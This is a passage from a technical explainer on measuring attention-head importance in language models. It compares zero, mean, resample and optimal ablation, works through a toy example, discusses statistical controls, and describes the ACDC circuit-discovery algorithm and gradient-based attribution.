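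Training pushes the average gradient term towards zero on text like the training data. Shrinking a head's $W_O$ by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ and adding $\varepsilon\bar h$ to the layer's bias changes the head's contribution to $h - \varepsilon\delta$, a small step towards mean-ablation. Training can make this change or its opposite, so at a minimum of the training loss neither lowers the loss, and the average of $g\cdot\delta$ is zero. Weight decay stops training slightly short of that minimum. On general text, the loss change from a modest deviation should therefore come mainly from curvature. On a narrow task, the gradient term can be large and have either sign, because training brings its average close to zero over all text, not over that task alone. Head 10.7 can therefore lower the loss on OpenWebText while making the right answer less likely on IOI.

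*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives a similar quadratic score for replacing a head's output with any constant, using only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. Under idealised conditions, its score for removing a head is proportional to the average squared norm of the head's output. The formula above, with $h$ in place of $\delta$, gives the same result if the gradient term vanishes and the curvature is equal in every direction. One could then rank heads by output size without ablating them. But moving in a direction that raises all the logits equally leaves the loss unchanged, so if such directions exist, the curvature can't be equal in every direction.

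The expansion is accurate only for small deviations. It also explains why some automated circuit discovery methods can use gradients instead of ablations.

### A worked example with three heads

Take a model with two logits and no LayerNorm. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 equally often, and the first logit is the right one when $y = +1$. Three heads write directly to the logits:

- Head A writes $s(10, 10)$, where $s$ is a random sign unrelated to the label.
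- Head B writes $y(1, -1)$, which always favours the right answer.
- Head C always writes $(1.5, -1.5)$, and a fixed bias of $(-1.5, 1.5)$ cancels it.

If each head's value vector is a single number ($s$, $y$ and 1), then $W_O$ is a single column and its Frobenius norm equals the length of the output.

| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 14.1 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| Loss change under mean-ablation (nats) | 0 | 0.566 | 0 |
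| Loss change under zero-ablation (nats) | 0 | 0.566 | 0.533 |

In the intact model, the correct logit exceeds the incorrect one by 2, so the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-2}) = 0.127$ nats. Head A has by far the largest norm, but it adds the same amount to both logits, which doesn't change the softmax output. Its average output is zero, so mean-ablating it is the same as zero-ablating it, and neither changes the loss.

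Head B's average output is also zero, so mean-ablating it replaces its output with zero. The logits are then equal whatever the label, and the loss rises to $\ln 2 = 0.693$. Head B has the smallest norm, but it is the only head whose output carries information about the label.

Head C's output never varies, so mean-ablation replaces it with the same vector and the loss doesn't change. Zero-ablation removes that vector, which had been cancelling the bias. When $y = +1$, the right logit is 1 below the wrong one and the loss rises by 1.186 nats. When $y = -1$, the right logit is 5 above the wrong one and the loss falls by 0.120. The average is a rise of 0.533, nearly as large as head B's, even though C carries no information. The model needs C's constant as long as the bias stays fixed, but deleting both would leave the loss unchanged, so whether C is important depends on the question.

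The second-order formula gives exactly zero for A and C. For B, the gradient term is 0.238 and the curvature term is 0.210, for a total of 0.448. This is about four fifths of the true value, and higher-order terms account for the rest.

In a model with LayerNorm, removing head A could still change the loss a little in either direction, through its effect on the divisor.

### Full and pattern-preserving ablation

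The procedure above is a full ablation, in which every later component recomputes its output. Later heads may attend to different tokens once the ablated head's output is replaced by its mean, and some may compensate for the ablation.

Olsson and colleagues mostly used a different version, pattern-preserving ablation. They ran the model once and saved every head's attention weights. On a second run, they replaced the chosen head's output with zeros and forced all heads to use the saved weights. The ablation could then change the value vectors that later heads read from each token, but not where those heads attended. The method also works with an average in place of zeros.

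Freezing the attention weights makes each head a linear function of its input. In a model with no MLP layers, pattern-preserving ablation therefore subtracts from the logits every term that passes through the ablated head, apart from the effect of LayerNorm. Olsson and colleagues used this ablation to study induction heads. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises the probability that the same token comes next. In small attention-only models, these heads appeared to account for almost all of the improvement in prediction that comes from more context. In models with MLP layers, the terms are no longer simply additive, and Olsson and colleagues treat the ablation results as only suggestive.

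The method misses heads whose function is to direct other heads' attention, such as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit. Freezing the name movers' attention would keep it on "Mary" even with the S-inhibition heads ablated, so the measurement would miss most of their effect.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, tried both full and pattern-preserving ablation and got similar results. However, they measured how well a model's predictions match human reading times, and the two methods could still differ on a task like IOI. Full ablation is the safer test of whether a model needs a head. Comparing its result with the pattern-preserving one gives an idea of how much of the head's influence comes from changing later attention patterns.

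*Successor Heads* describes another way to divide up the effect. One ablates the head as usual and runs the later layers, then subtracts the replacement from the final residual stream and adds back the head's original output. The effect that remains is indirect, passing through later components.

### What to measure

Accuracy is a poor substitute for the loss because it changes only when the model's top choice changes. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying examples right, although the right word's average log-probability was −0.83, or a probability of about 44%. Ablating one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 nats on average, which would reduce a probability of 44% to about 29%. A word with a probability of 29% can still be the model's top choice, so accuracy could miss much of this drop. On a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, the model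 got every answer wrong before any ablation, so ablation could not lower its accuracy. The log-probability of the right answer, −7.44 on average, could still rise or fall.

The average loss change can also hide that a head helps on some tokens and hurts on others. McDougall and colleagues found that, on a random sample of OpenWebText, almost all heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 were harmful on most completions, even though their average effect was beneficial.

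One can instead average the absolute change in loss at each token. When McDougall and colleagues tested their account of head 10.7 as a suppressor of copying, the account recovered 82% of the head's effect on the net loss but only 45% of the absolute change. They attributed the gap to a long tail of cases in which the head isn't very useful.

Another option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact and the ablated model's predictions. It equals the average loss change if the next token were drawn from the intact model's probabilities. It is never negative, so helpful and harmful changes can't cancel. A high KL divergence with a loss change near zero means the head changes the predictions a lot without making them better or worse overall. It makes sense to report both measures, since they come from the same two runs.

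Scores that subtract one loss from another need extra care because they can improve when the model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues measured learning from context by subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th. By this score, ablating most of the heads that weren't induction heads seemed to improve the model. They suggest that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or context, so when ablation damages the model's use of general knowledge, context has more to contribute and the score improves.

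### How certain the number is

The two runs use the same tokens, which makes the loss change much more precise than either loss. Compute the average difference $d_k$ for each of $n$ documents. With documents of equal length, a 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_k$. Suppose an ablation raises the loss by 0.01 nats over 1,000 documents. The loss itself varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the differences vary by only 0.03. The interval is then 0.01 ± 0.002. If one ran the two models on separate samples of 1,000 documents each, it would be 0.01 ± 0.044, and the effect would be invisible.

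Documents should be the unit of observation because tokens in the same document aren't independent. If a head matters only for computer code, one long program can supply thousands of tokens with a large effect, and counting each token as a separate observation would make the interval far too narrow. When documents differ in length, it is easier to bootstrap, which means drawing documents at random with replacement, recomputing the loss change, repeating this a few thousand times, and taking the middle 95% of the results. Huang did this with 2,000 resamples of the examples.

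Such an interval doesn't account for the choice of reference text. Repeating the measurement with an average from a fresh sample shows how much that choice affects the result.

Testing many heads also produces false positives. Even if no head in GPT-2 small had any effect, about 7 of the 144 intervals would exclude zero by chance. Aoyama and Wilcox had this problem when they ablated heads one at a time to find out which ones made models' predictions less like human reading. In a 70-million-parameter model, the more a head behaved like an induction head, the more its removal improved the fit to one set of reading times (r = 0.7). But this was one of 200 correlations, covering five models, five stages of training, four sets of reading times and two head scores. None remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and Aoyama and Wilcox concluded that the data didn't support attributing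 the mismatch to specific heads.

### Controls and held-out data

The heads at the top of a ranking got there partly by luck, so their measured effects tend to be too large. Picking the heads on one part of the data and measuring their effects on another corrects this. In Huang's study, the rankings from the two halves of the data were very similar (rank correlation 0.974), so luck played only a small part.

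Even a precisely measured loss change needs a comparison, because removing any head may raise the loss somewhat. Huang compared the top five heads with 1,000 random sets of five, and with 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the top five. Matching the layers matters because heads in some layers may have larger effects regardless of their function. These controls require no extra runs because they reuse the effects already measured for single heads.

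Huang also measured how specific the heads were to copying by subtracting their average effect on addition from their average effect on copying. The effects below are in nats, measured on the held-out half of the copying examples.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the top five heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Average effect of random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Average effect of heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
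| Copying effect minus addition effect, top five | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| p-value for that difference against random heads | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In both models, none of the 1,000 random sets matched the top five heads on copying. The specificity result for GPT-2 small was much weaker, and a rerun with 500 examples per task weakened it further, to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The five heads clearly matter for copying in GPT-2 small, but they may matter about as much for other tasks.

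When researchers ablate many heads at once, they need new runs for the controls. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) ablates random heads from one chosen layer at a time, and takes the rest from other layers if that layer has too few. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses sixteen random sets of heads for one of its loss-based measures. To handle heads that belong to two groups, it excludes the top 2% of function-vector heads before ablating induction heads, and vice versa. Function-vector heads carry information about what task the prompt sets.

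Huang's top five heads in GPT-2 small are 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. Induction heads are the standard explanation for copying a repeated sequence, but an induction head depends on the output of a head in an earlier layer, so the three in layer 0 can't be induction heads. They may process the words in some way that the rest of the model needs, or later layers may just rely on their average output, as the bias relies on head C in the example above. Zero-ablation can't distinguish these explanations. Mean-ablation could help because it would leave the average in place, but Huang lists it as a check that the study didn't run.

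## Choosing what replaces the head's output

Ablating a head means putting some other vector in place of its output, and the choice of vector can change the measured effect several-fold. Most researchers use one of four replacements:

- Zero-ablation uses the zero vector.
- Mean-ablation uses the head's average output over a reference distribution.
- Resample ablation uses the head's output on another input, drawn at random.
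- Optimal ablation uses the constant vector that leaves the loss lowest.

None of these four replacements depends on the text the model is processing. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last one and call all four total ablations, because each removes everything in the head's output that could distinguish one test input from another. Since all four remove the same information, that information can't explain any difference between the loss changes they give.

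Li and Janson split the damage from replacing a head's output into two parts. Deletion is the harm from losing the information in that output. Spoofing is the harm from giving later layers misleading input. The replacement may resemble the head's output on some other text, so that the model treats "Mary" as "Anna". It may also conflict with the other heads' outputs, giving later layers a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

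### What each replacement tests

Zero-ablation tests the effect of removing a head without adjusting anything else, by replacing its output with the zero vector. How far this pushes the model from familiar activations depends on the head. Zero is an ordinary value for a head whose outputs cluster around it, but if the outputs cluster far from zero, later layers were trained with that contribution always present.

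Mean-ablation replaces the head's output with its average over the reference texts. This keeps any part of the output that is the same on every text, so it tests how much the model depends on the way the output changes with the input. The average has a lower mean squared distance from the head's actual outputs on those texts than any other constant, but it can be a vector the head never produces. For example, if a head sometimes outputs one vector and sometimes a very different one, the average lies between them.

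Resample ablation replaces the head's output with the output it produces on a different text. The replacement therefore has a normal length and is typical on its own, though its combination with the rest of the residual stream may not be. Its average squared distance from the correct output is twice as large as under mean-ablation, because the replacement varies as much as the output it replaces. In the three-head example, head B always favours the right answer, and mean-ablating it raises the loss by 0.566 nats. Resampling gives it the output for the wrong label half the time and raises the loss by exactly 1 nat on average, with the additional 0.434 nats due to spoofing.

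Optimal ablation replaces the head's output with the constant vector that gives the lowest loss, which tests how well the model could do with no information from the head. Later layers may process this constant as they would when the head detects nothing, or it may be a compromise across many possible inputs. It need not be close to the vectors the head normally writes.

In models with bias vectors, resample and optimal ablation have the same advantage as mean-ablation. Moving a constant between the head's output and the layer's output bias does not affect the change in loss that they measure.

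### Optimal ablation defined

Let $L(a)$ be the average loss on the test text when the constant vector $a$ replaces the head's output. Optimal ablation uses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a L(a), \qquad \Delta L_{\text{opt}} = L(a^*) - L(\text{intact model})$$

The proof that no other total ablation gives a smaller loss change takes two lines:

1. For any constant $a$, including zero and the mean, $L(a^*) \le L(a)$ by definition.
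2. For a random replacement $A$ drawn independently of the text, the expected loss is $\mathbb E_A[L(A)]$, an average of values that are all at least $L(a^*)$.

Subtracting the intact model's loss from both sides gives the result for loss changes.

A single optimal vector for all positions won't necessarily beat a separate average for each position, so a comparison with per-position averages should use a separately optimised constant for each position too. The guarantee also holds only on the text used to find $a^*$. The constant should be fitted on one sample and the loss measured on another, because using the same sample for both tends to underestimate the loss.

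There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which takes many more runs of the model than computing an average. It makes sense to optimise the 64-number result $r$ instead of the full output, because otherwise the search can end at a vector that $W_O$ could never produce.

Li and Janson also measure the loss against the intact model's own predictions rather than the actual next tokens. For a single head, this loss is the KL divergence described earlier, so a head that hurts the model on a task still gets a positive score. If the target were the actual next tokens, optimal ablation of such a head could lower the loss.

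### When the replacements should agree

A second-order approximation shows what separates the four methods. The KL divergence is zero when the replacement equals the real output $h$ and can't go below zero, so its gradient there is zero and only the curvature matters. Let $K$ be the curvature matrix. For a replacement $a$, the divergence is roughly

$$D(a) \approx \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\left[(a-h)^\top K\,(a-h)\right]$$

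Suppose first that $K$ is the same for every input. Splitting $h$ into its mean $\bar h$ and deviation $\delta$ gives

$$D(a) \approx \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\left[\delta^\top K\,\delta\right] + \tfrac12\,(a-\bar h)^\top K\,(a-\bar h)$$

Under mean-ablation the second term disappears, so the mean is also the optimal constant. Zero-ablation adds $\tfrac12\,\bar h^\top K\,\bar h$, which is small if the average output has a small norm or lies in a direction that has little effect on later layers. Resampling doubles the first term. All four methods would then rank heads in much the same order, except that zero-ablation would give a higher rank to heads with a large constant output, such as head C in the three-head example.

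In a real model, the curvature differs between inputs. The optimal constant is then a weighted average that favours the inputs on which errors cost most:

$$a^* = \left(\mathbb E[K]\right)^{-1}\mathbb E[K h]$$

The constant that minimizes the average loss can be far from the mean output. In a made-up example, a head outputs a single number, 0 on half of all texts and 10 on the rest. Replacing that number with one that is off by $e$ raises the loss by $9e^2$ when the output is 0 and by $e^2$ when it is 10. The constant that minimizes the average loss is then 1, while the mean is 5.

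| Replacement | Value | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 50 |
| Mean | 5 | 125 |
| Resample | 0 or 10 | 250 |
| Optimal | 1 | 45 |

Zero-ablation does less damage than mean-ablation here because zero happens to be the right output for the sensitive texts. Mean-ablation usually does less damage, but this is not guaranteed.

If a head affects only the logits and the model has no LayerNorm, the loss $L(a)$ is a convex function of the head's output $a$. The loss at the average output is then never higher than the average of the losses, so mean-ablation can't raise the loss more than resampling from the same distribution does on average. If later layers process the head's output, mean-ablation can raise the loss more.

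### Li and Janson's comparison on IOI

Li and Janson tested the methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, ablating attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different, randomly chosen names. This ablation is only partial, because the replacement still depends on the rest of the sentence. It removes information about the names but keeps most other information.

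For the median component, the table shows the loss change under optimal ablation as a share of the loss change under each method. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of components matched the counterfactual ranking.

| Replacement | Optimal loss change as a share of this one | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
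| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over counterfactual sentences | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero-ablation changed the loss nine times as much as optimal ablation did, and mean-ablation changed it three times as much. By Li and Janson's definition, two thirds of the loss change under mean-ablation was spoofing. The figures also imply that resampling changed the loss a little under twice as much as mean-ablation did, though this is rough because each figure is a separate median. That ratio is close to the factor of two in the constant-curvature approximation, but the approximation clearly fails in another respect, because it predicts that the mean and optimal constants would do equally well.

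The correlations show that the choice of method affects the ranking, especially for zero-ablation, so the methods differ by more than a constant factor. However, the correlations measure agreement with counterfactual ablation, not with a known truth. Li and Janson chose that benchmark because a replacement from a nearly identical sentence rarely conflicts with the other components. Counterfactual ablation can still spoof, since it supplies the wrong names, and it can't be used without suitable pairs of sentences. The table also pools heads with MLP blocks, so it doesn't give the correlation for heads alone.

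Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation has limits too. Some components may always convey strong, exact information about the input, in which case no constant is neutral. A well-chosen constant could also activate mechanisms that the intact model doesn't use for the task, though they consider this unlikely for complex tasks because dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. A small loss change under optimal ablation still doesn't prove that the intact model ignores the head, only that the model can do without the head's information when given the right constant.

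### Comparing constants across models

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared constant replacement values on four models: OPT 1.3B, Mistral 7B, RoBERTa Large and an image model. They ablated individual entries of the heads' results $r$, chosen at random from the whole model, in steps of 10% until none were left. Besides zero and the mean, they tried "peak ablation", which sets each entry to its most common value. They expected this value to be close to the entry's default when the input contains nothing relevant.

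They also replaced entries with their values on three kinds of artificial text: random characters, random tokens and text generated by OPT. The table shows the cross-entropy loss of the language models with half the entries ablated, averaged over three random selections.

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 2.24 | 1.89 | 3.75 |
| Peak | 2.93 | 2.35 | 5.00 |
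| Mean | 3.09 | 2.43 | 5.19 |
| Zero | 3.19 | 2.49 | 5.33 |
| Random characters | 4.53 | 4.52 | 8.68 |
| Random tokens | 4.89 | 4.71 | 7.85 |
| Generated text | 4.26 | 5.88 | 10.09 |

The three constants gave similar losses. In OPT, the zero-ablation result varied by 0.24 between selections, which was more than it differed from the mean-ablation result. In the image model, all three were within 0.06 of each other. Pochinkov and colleagues attribute the similarity to how the activations are distributed. Most entries vary roughly symmetrically around zero, so their mean and peak are close to zero. A minority of entries don't follow this pattern, including one in RoBERTa that had two peaks, neither at zero.

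This doesn't necessarily contradict the ninefold gap on IOI, because the experiments measured different things. Li and Janson compared zero with an optimised constant, while Pochinkov and colleagues compared only simple constants. Ablating half of all entries at random also averages over many heads, which could hide the effect of a few heads with large constant outputs. The experiment therefore gives little reason to treat zero and mean as interchangeable for any particular head.

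### Recent results that point in different directions

In an experiment on Gemma-2-2B, replacing a head's output with zero led to the opposite conclusion from replacing it with its mean. A researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12. The autoencoder rewrites the stream as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. One feature seemed to indicate induction because it responded when a word or phrase occurred for the second time. The researcher then ablated the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 sequences with a repeated token and recorded how much the feature's activation changed.

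| Head | Zero-ablation | Mean-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Zero-ablation suggested that head 3 drives the feature. Mean-ablating any of these four heads didn't lower it, and mean-ablating any head in the layer changed it by no more than about 14%. But with either method, ablating head 6 cut a different feature, for parallel or repeated phrasing, by about 30%.

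The researcher blamed zero-ablation for pushing the model outside its training distribution, but the averages used for mean-ablation could also explain the result. They came from the same 2,000 sequences, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3 writes much the same signal whenever something repeats, part of that signal survives in the average, and mean-ablation leaves it in place. Averaging over ordinary text would help to separate the two explanations. The experiment covers one layer of one model and measures a feature's activation, not the loss.

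Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, got nearly the same result from both methods. To find the heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for mathematics, they zero-ablated many random sets of heads and used regression to estimate each head's share of the drop in accuracy. They then ablated the top five heads with each method. The changes below are in percentage points.

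| Test | Zero-ablation | Mean-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | −40.6 | −36.3 |
| Arithmetic | −60.2 | −55.4 |
| Four general benchmarks, average | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The small gap on GSM8K is well within the variation between repeats (a standard deviation of about 6 points). Choosing the heads by zero-ablation should have favoured heads that look important under that method, so the agreement is fairly strong evidence that the model's performance depends on how these heads respond to the input, and not only on their constant output.

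Bair and colleagues also found "universal" heads, whose removal harms many abilities. Zero-ablation and mean-ablation might well give different results for these heads. Zero-ablating head 31 in the first layer lowered coding accuracy by 47 points and the general benchmarks by 13. This head attends overwhelmingly to the start token, whose value vector in the first layer is the same in every text, so the head's output may be nearly constant. If so, mean-ablation would do far less damage. Bair and colleagues don't report mean-ablation results for the universal heads.

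In the *Thinking Sparks!* pilot described earlier, mean-ablation barely distinguished heads in a reasoning circuit from heads in the base model's circuit. Park and colleagues give two main reasons for switching to zero-ablation. Their prompts were too varied for a well-matched reference distribution, and they wanted to know the effect of removing a group of heads completely, which is how pruning studies usually measure importance. They treat a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model depends on the heads, as tested by complete removal, and they leave resample and optimal ablation to future work.

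Zero-ablation separated the groups, but not consistently. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score on the AMC competition fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the base model's heads. The order reversed on the harder 2025 AIME, where the score fell from 26.6 to 16.6 without the reasoning heads and to 23.3 without the base model's heads. Removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced every score to zero, while in the 7-billion-parameter model the same kind of ablation lowered the AMC score by only 2.4 points. As with Huang's layer 0 heads, zero-ablation alone can't show whether the smaller model needed those heads' information or only their average output.

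### How the reference distribution changes the answer

Mean and resample ablation both need a reference distribution. If the average output $m$ comes from text unlike the test text, the constant-curvature approximation predicts an extra loss of $\tfrac12(m-\bar h)^\top K(m-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the average on the test text. Zero-ablation is the special case $m = 0$. Mean-ablation is meant to avoid this extra loss, but a poorly matched reference distribution brings it back.

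Reference texts that closely match the test text also have a drawback, because the average keeps whatever they have in common. Suppose a head writes one vector on computer code and the opposite vector on prose, and later layers use it to tell the two apart. If both the test text and the reference text are code, mean-ablation replaces the vector with itself and the loss doesn't change. If the reference is an equal mix of code and prose, the average is zero and the loss on code may rise sharply. Both results are correct. The first shows that the head doesn't help distinguish one piece of code from another, and the second shows that the model uses the head to recognise code.

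Likewise, an average over IOI sentences can keep the information that a name should come next but remove the information about which name. An average over general text removes most of both. The choice between two closely matched references may matter little. In Li and Janson's comparison, averaging over the original sentences gave almost the same figures as averaging over the versions with changed names.

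Artificial references are riskier. When Pochinkov and colleagues ablated half of the entries, text generated by OPT was the least harmful source of resampled values for OPT and the most harmful for Mistral. When they ablated 90%, it was the most harmful source for OPT, but random characters were the most harmful for Mistral, with a loss of 12.71 compared with 7.25 for random tokens. Standard resample ablation draws from the same kind of text as the test, so these losses reflect the choice of source more than resampling itself.

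### Which replacement to use

For a first pass over all heads on general text, a sensible default is mean-ablation, using each head's average output on the same kind of text. It needs only one extra run to compute the averages. Optimal ablation takes more compute and can't give a larger loss change than mean-ablation on the same data, so it isn't needed for heads whose loss change under mean-ablation is already small.

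Optimal ablation is worth the extra computation when a head has a large mean-ablation loss and one wants to know how much of it comes from lost information. It is also useful for a narrow task on which the ordinary mean might cause errors in later layers. Counterfactual pairs are more precise for testing whether a head carries one particular detail, such as a name, provided one can write them. Resample ablation suits claims that a head's output is unaffected by some feature of the input. If the claim is right, swapping the head's outputs between texts that differ only in that feature should leave the loss unchanged.

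Zero-ablation measures how much the loss changes when an engineer deletes a head and changes nothing else. But the engineer can usually keep the loss lower by adding the head's average output, or the optimal constant, to the layer's output bias, which adds almost no computation when the model runs. The loss change under that replacement is then the right measure of the effect of pruning the head. Zero-ablation is still useful alongside mean-ablation as a diagnostic, because a head mainly supplies a constant if zero-ablation changes the loss a lot and mean-ablation barely changes it.

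## Finding important heads with automated circuit discovery

Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, so the change in loss combines all the head's effects into one number. To find which components depend on the head, researchers replace its output for one later component at a time. Doing this by hand is slow, even in a small model. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated this search with the ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

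### From heads to connections

If $o_w$ is what component $w$ adds to the residual stream, and the token embedding counts as a component too, the input to a later component $v$ is

$$x_v = \sum_{w \text{ before } v} o_w$$

The edge from $w$ to $v$ stands for one term of this sum. To remove the edge, one replaces that term with $o'_w$, the output of $w$ on a corrupted prompt that lacks the behaviour under study:

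$$x_v \to x_v - o_w + o'_w$$

All other components still receive the original $o_w$. Ablating a head has the same effect as removing every edge that leaves it, so it is a coarser version of the same test.

Conmy and colleagues usually split each head's input into three, since a head reads the residual stream separately for its queries, keys and values. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small can read from 144 earlier components (the embedding, 132 heads and 11 MLP layers), so it has 432 incoming edges. The whole graph has 32,923 edges. Testing every combination is impossible, so ACDC goes through the edges once and decides whether to keep each one.

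### The ACDC algorithm

1. Choose prompts that show the behaviour, and a corrupted version of each. For the IOI task, the corrupted sentences mention three different names, so no name is the right answer.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every component's output.
3. Start with the full graph $G$ as the current circuit $H$, and sort the components from output to input.
4. At each component, take the incoming edges one at a time, normally starting with those from the latest layers. Put the corrupted value on the edge and run the original prompts again.
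5. Delete the edge for good if this raises the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions by less than a threshold $\tau$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H \text{ without the edge}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

6. Continue until no components are left.

ACDC keeps a head if the remaining edges connect it to both the input and the output. Once a head has lost all its outgoing edges, changing its inputs can't affect the predictions, so ACDC deletes its incoming edges too.

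### Which known circuits ACDC recovered

The original tests, from 2023, used small models in which researchers had already traced circuits by hand. In one task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and favours two-digit numbers above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all in the known circuit and covering all five of its component types. But Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC missed about three quarters of them.

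On IOI, a run with threshold $\tau = 0.0575$ took eight minutes and kept nine heads. All nine belong to the 26-head circuit described earlier, and they include name movers and S-inhibition heads. The run missed both negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10. Lowering the threshold to 0.00398 recovered them, but the resulting circuit had 443 edges and included heads outside the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. These extra heads aren't necessarily errors, because a circuit found by hand can be incomplete.

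Conmy and colleagues also varied the threshold and measured how well ACDC separated the edges of the known circuits from all other edges. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation. The docstring task uses a four-layer model that predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

| Score to optimise and replacement value | Docstring | Greater-than | IOI |
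|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, corrupted outputs | 0.982 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| Task score, corrupted outputs | 0.972 | 0.461 | 0.589 |
| KL divergence, zeros | 0.906 | 0.701 | 0.539 |

Replacing edges with zeros instead of corrupted outputs made the results worse on all three tasks. But on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros and scored only 0.679 and 0.200 with corrupted outputs. These were the only models whose true circuits were certain.

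### How ACDC's verdict differs from a loss change

ACDC either keeps or discards a head for one task, whereas mean ablation measures the change in loss on general text. The result depends on how far predictions move from the intact model's, whether or not they get worse. Removing head 10.7, a negative name mover, changes the predictions on IOI, so ACDC can keep it if the threshold is low enough. When Conmy and colleagues optimised the logit difference instead, ACDC didn't recover the negative name movers at any threshold, because those heads lower the logit difference.

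How much removing an edge raises the KL divergence also depends on which edges ACDC has already removed. Suppose heads P and Q each have one edge to the output and supply much the same information. Removing either edge first raises the KL divergence by 0.03, and then removing the other raises it by another 0.20. With $\tau = 0.05$, ACDC removes whichever head it tests first and keeps the other. It keeps both with $\tau = 0.02$ and neither with $\tau = 0.25$. Ablating each head on its own would give both a score of 0.03.

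Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer with this kind of redundancy, in which an MLP layer gives the same output if either of two heads is active. ACDC kept only one of the two. In an experiment on induction, they got better results when they tested each layer's heads in increasing order of index, although the numbering of heads is arbitrary.

The threshold limits the damage from each deletion, but not the total. The KL divergence starts at zero and each deletion adds less than $\tau$, so the only guarantee is

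$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{final}}) < \tau \times \text{number of deleted edges}$$

With a threshold of $\tau = 0.095$ on the docstring task, ACDC kept 34 of 1,377 edges. The final KL divergence was 1.2, about 13 times the threshold.

### Gradient shortcuts

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests, and some of Conmy and colleagues' larger searches took several hours even on GPT-2 small. A gradient can simultaneously estimate the effect of removing each individual head or edge.

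Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put an imaginary gate $\xi$ on each head, so that it writes $\xi h$ instead of $h$. The gate is 1 in the intact model, and setting it to 0 zero-ablates the head. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the gate is $g \cdot h$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output. The gate score is the average size of this derivative:

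$$I_h = \mathbb E\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \xi}\right| = \mathbb E\,|g \cdot h|$$

One forward and one backward pass over the text give every head's score. Michel and colleagues then divide the scores in each layer by their L2 norm. In their experiments, removing heads in order of this score worked better than removing them in order of their individually measured effects.

Attribution patching extends the idea to other replacement values. Replacing $h$ with any vector $a$ changes the loss, to first order, by

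$$\ell(a) - \ell(h) \approx g \cdot (a - h)$$

With $a = 0$ this is the gate score without its absolute value. With $a = \bar h$ it is the gradient term in the earlier expansion of the mean-ablation loss change, and with $a = h(x')$ it estimates the effect of substituting the output on a corrupted prompt. To score an edge, one uses the gradient with respect to the receiving component's input. If $F$ is the score for the task,

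$$\Delta F_{w \to v} \approx (o'_w - o_w) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_v}$$

For each pair of prompts, two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all 32,923 edges.

Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take the absolute value, because otherwise helpful and harmful effects on different examples cancel. Training pushes the average of $g \cdot h$ towards zero on the training data, as it does the gradient term for mean-ablation. Taking the absolute value prevents this cancellation, but then the score can't show whether a head helps or harms on balance.

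Conmy and colleagues adapted the gate score to corrupted outputs and compared it with ACDC. On IOI, its area under the curve was 0.789 for edges, against 0.869 for ACDC. The gap was larger when they counted components instead of edges (0.668 against 0.880), even though the gate score works on components and ACDC works on edges. They also mention later work in which gradient estimates for individual edges were very effective.

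### Where the first-order estimate fails

The estimate uses the slope of the loss at the intact model's output. If the loss is nearly flat there but steep further away, the estimate is much too small. Researchers call this saturation.

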